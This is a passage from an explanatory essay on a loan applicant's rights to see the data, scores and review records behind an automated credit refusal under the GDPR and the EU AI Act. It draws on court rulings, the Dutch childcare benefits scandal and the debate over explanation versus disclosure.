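Article 15 of the GDPR also gives people the right to a copy of their personal data, normally free and within a month. The applicant can ask for her form, the converted values the model received, and her score. If the record contains a house move she never made, she can prove the error from her own tenancy papers, without understanding the model, and require the lender to correct it.

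The applicant's right to the review record is weaker. In 2023 the Court of Justice considered the case of a customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S who wanted to know which employees had looked at his data (C-579/21). It held that he could learn when and why they had consulted it, but not who they were unless he needed their names to exercise his rights. The applicant could therefore probably learn that somebody reviewed her file at 14:52, but not that it was Marsh.

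| Record | Who can normally see it | What she could prove with it |
|---|---|---|
| Her form, converted inputs and score | Applicant | That the lender used a wrong value |
| Time and purpose of the review | Applicant | That someone opened the file, but not that they read it |
| Reasons for the refusal | Applicant | What the lender claims, which later evidence may contradict |
| Threshold and scoring formula | Authority or court, if the lender claims a trade secret | How far she fell short, and whether the stated reasons fit |
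| Version 4.2 and its technical documentation | Lender and regulator | Whether the score is reproducible and whether her phone affected it |
| Other applicants' records | Lender, regulator or court | Whether the lender treated similar people differently |

If she suspects discrimination, the items in the last two rows matter most, but she cannot get them on her own. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* explains that she can complain to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act. Complaining does not by itself entitle her to see what the authority finds.

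An equality body might take up her case. Under the amended Article 77, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority for documentation kept under the Act if they need it to do their job. Where necessary, the authority must get it from the provider or deployer without undue delay. Equality bodies also keep any powers they have under other laws to ask the lender directly.

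### Explanation in place of disclosure

Some legal scholars think explanation rights make secrecy easier to defend. They distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders see the documents, data or code, from explanation, in which outsiders receive an account the organisation has prepared. Once the law accepts explanation as transparency, an organisation can meet its duty without disclosing anything, and it controls what outsiders learn.

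Supporters of explanation answer that ordinary people could not understand the code anyway. Critics reply that journalists, researchers and regulators can read it on their behalf and report problems. When a model is secret, they have to infer how it works from the outside, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt or lost their children to foster care. People who tried to challenge the system were told that officials could not access its inputs. A right to explanation might have forced the authority to give each family a reason, but plausible individual reasons would have done little to expose the disproportionate flagging, which was visible only across many cases.

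Companies also object that disclosure would let people game their systems. Rudin answers that people can game a well-designed system only by doing what it is meant to reward. An applicant who pays off her debts to raise her score has become less likely to default. If she could raise it by borrowing a different phone, the lender should not be using data about her phone.

Consumer groups start from the applicant's position. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. The ruling in C-203/22 similarly treats a bare algorithm as an insufficient explanation.

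This reply is persuasive about what the applicant needs first. A raw log would show her a score of 1.0, a threshold of 1.5 and a list of converted values she might not recognise. If she is told "We counted a change of address in January against you" and she has lived in the same flat for ten years, she can dispute it the same day.

It does not answer the critics' objections about patterns or about false reasons that she cannot detect. The procedure for trade secrets in C-203/22 helps with false reasons, because an authority can check them against the lender's actual method. But it starts only when someone complains, and it covers one person's case at a time. If the lender has deleted the log and replaced version 4.2 by the time she complains, the authority may have little to examine except the lender's explanation.
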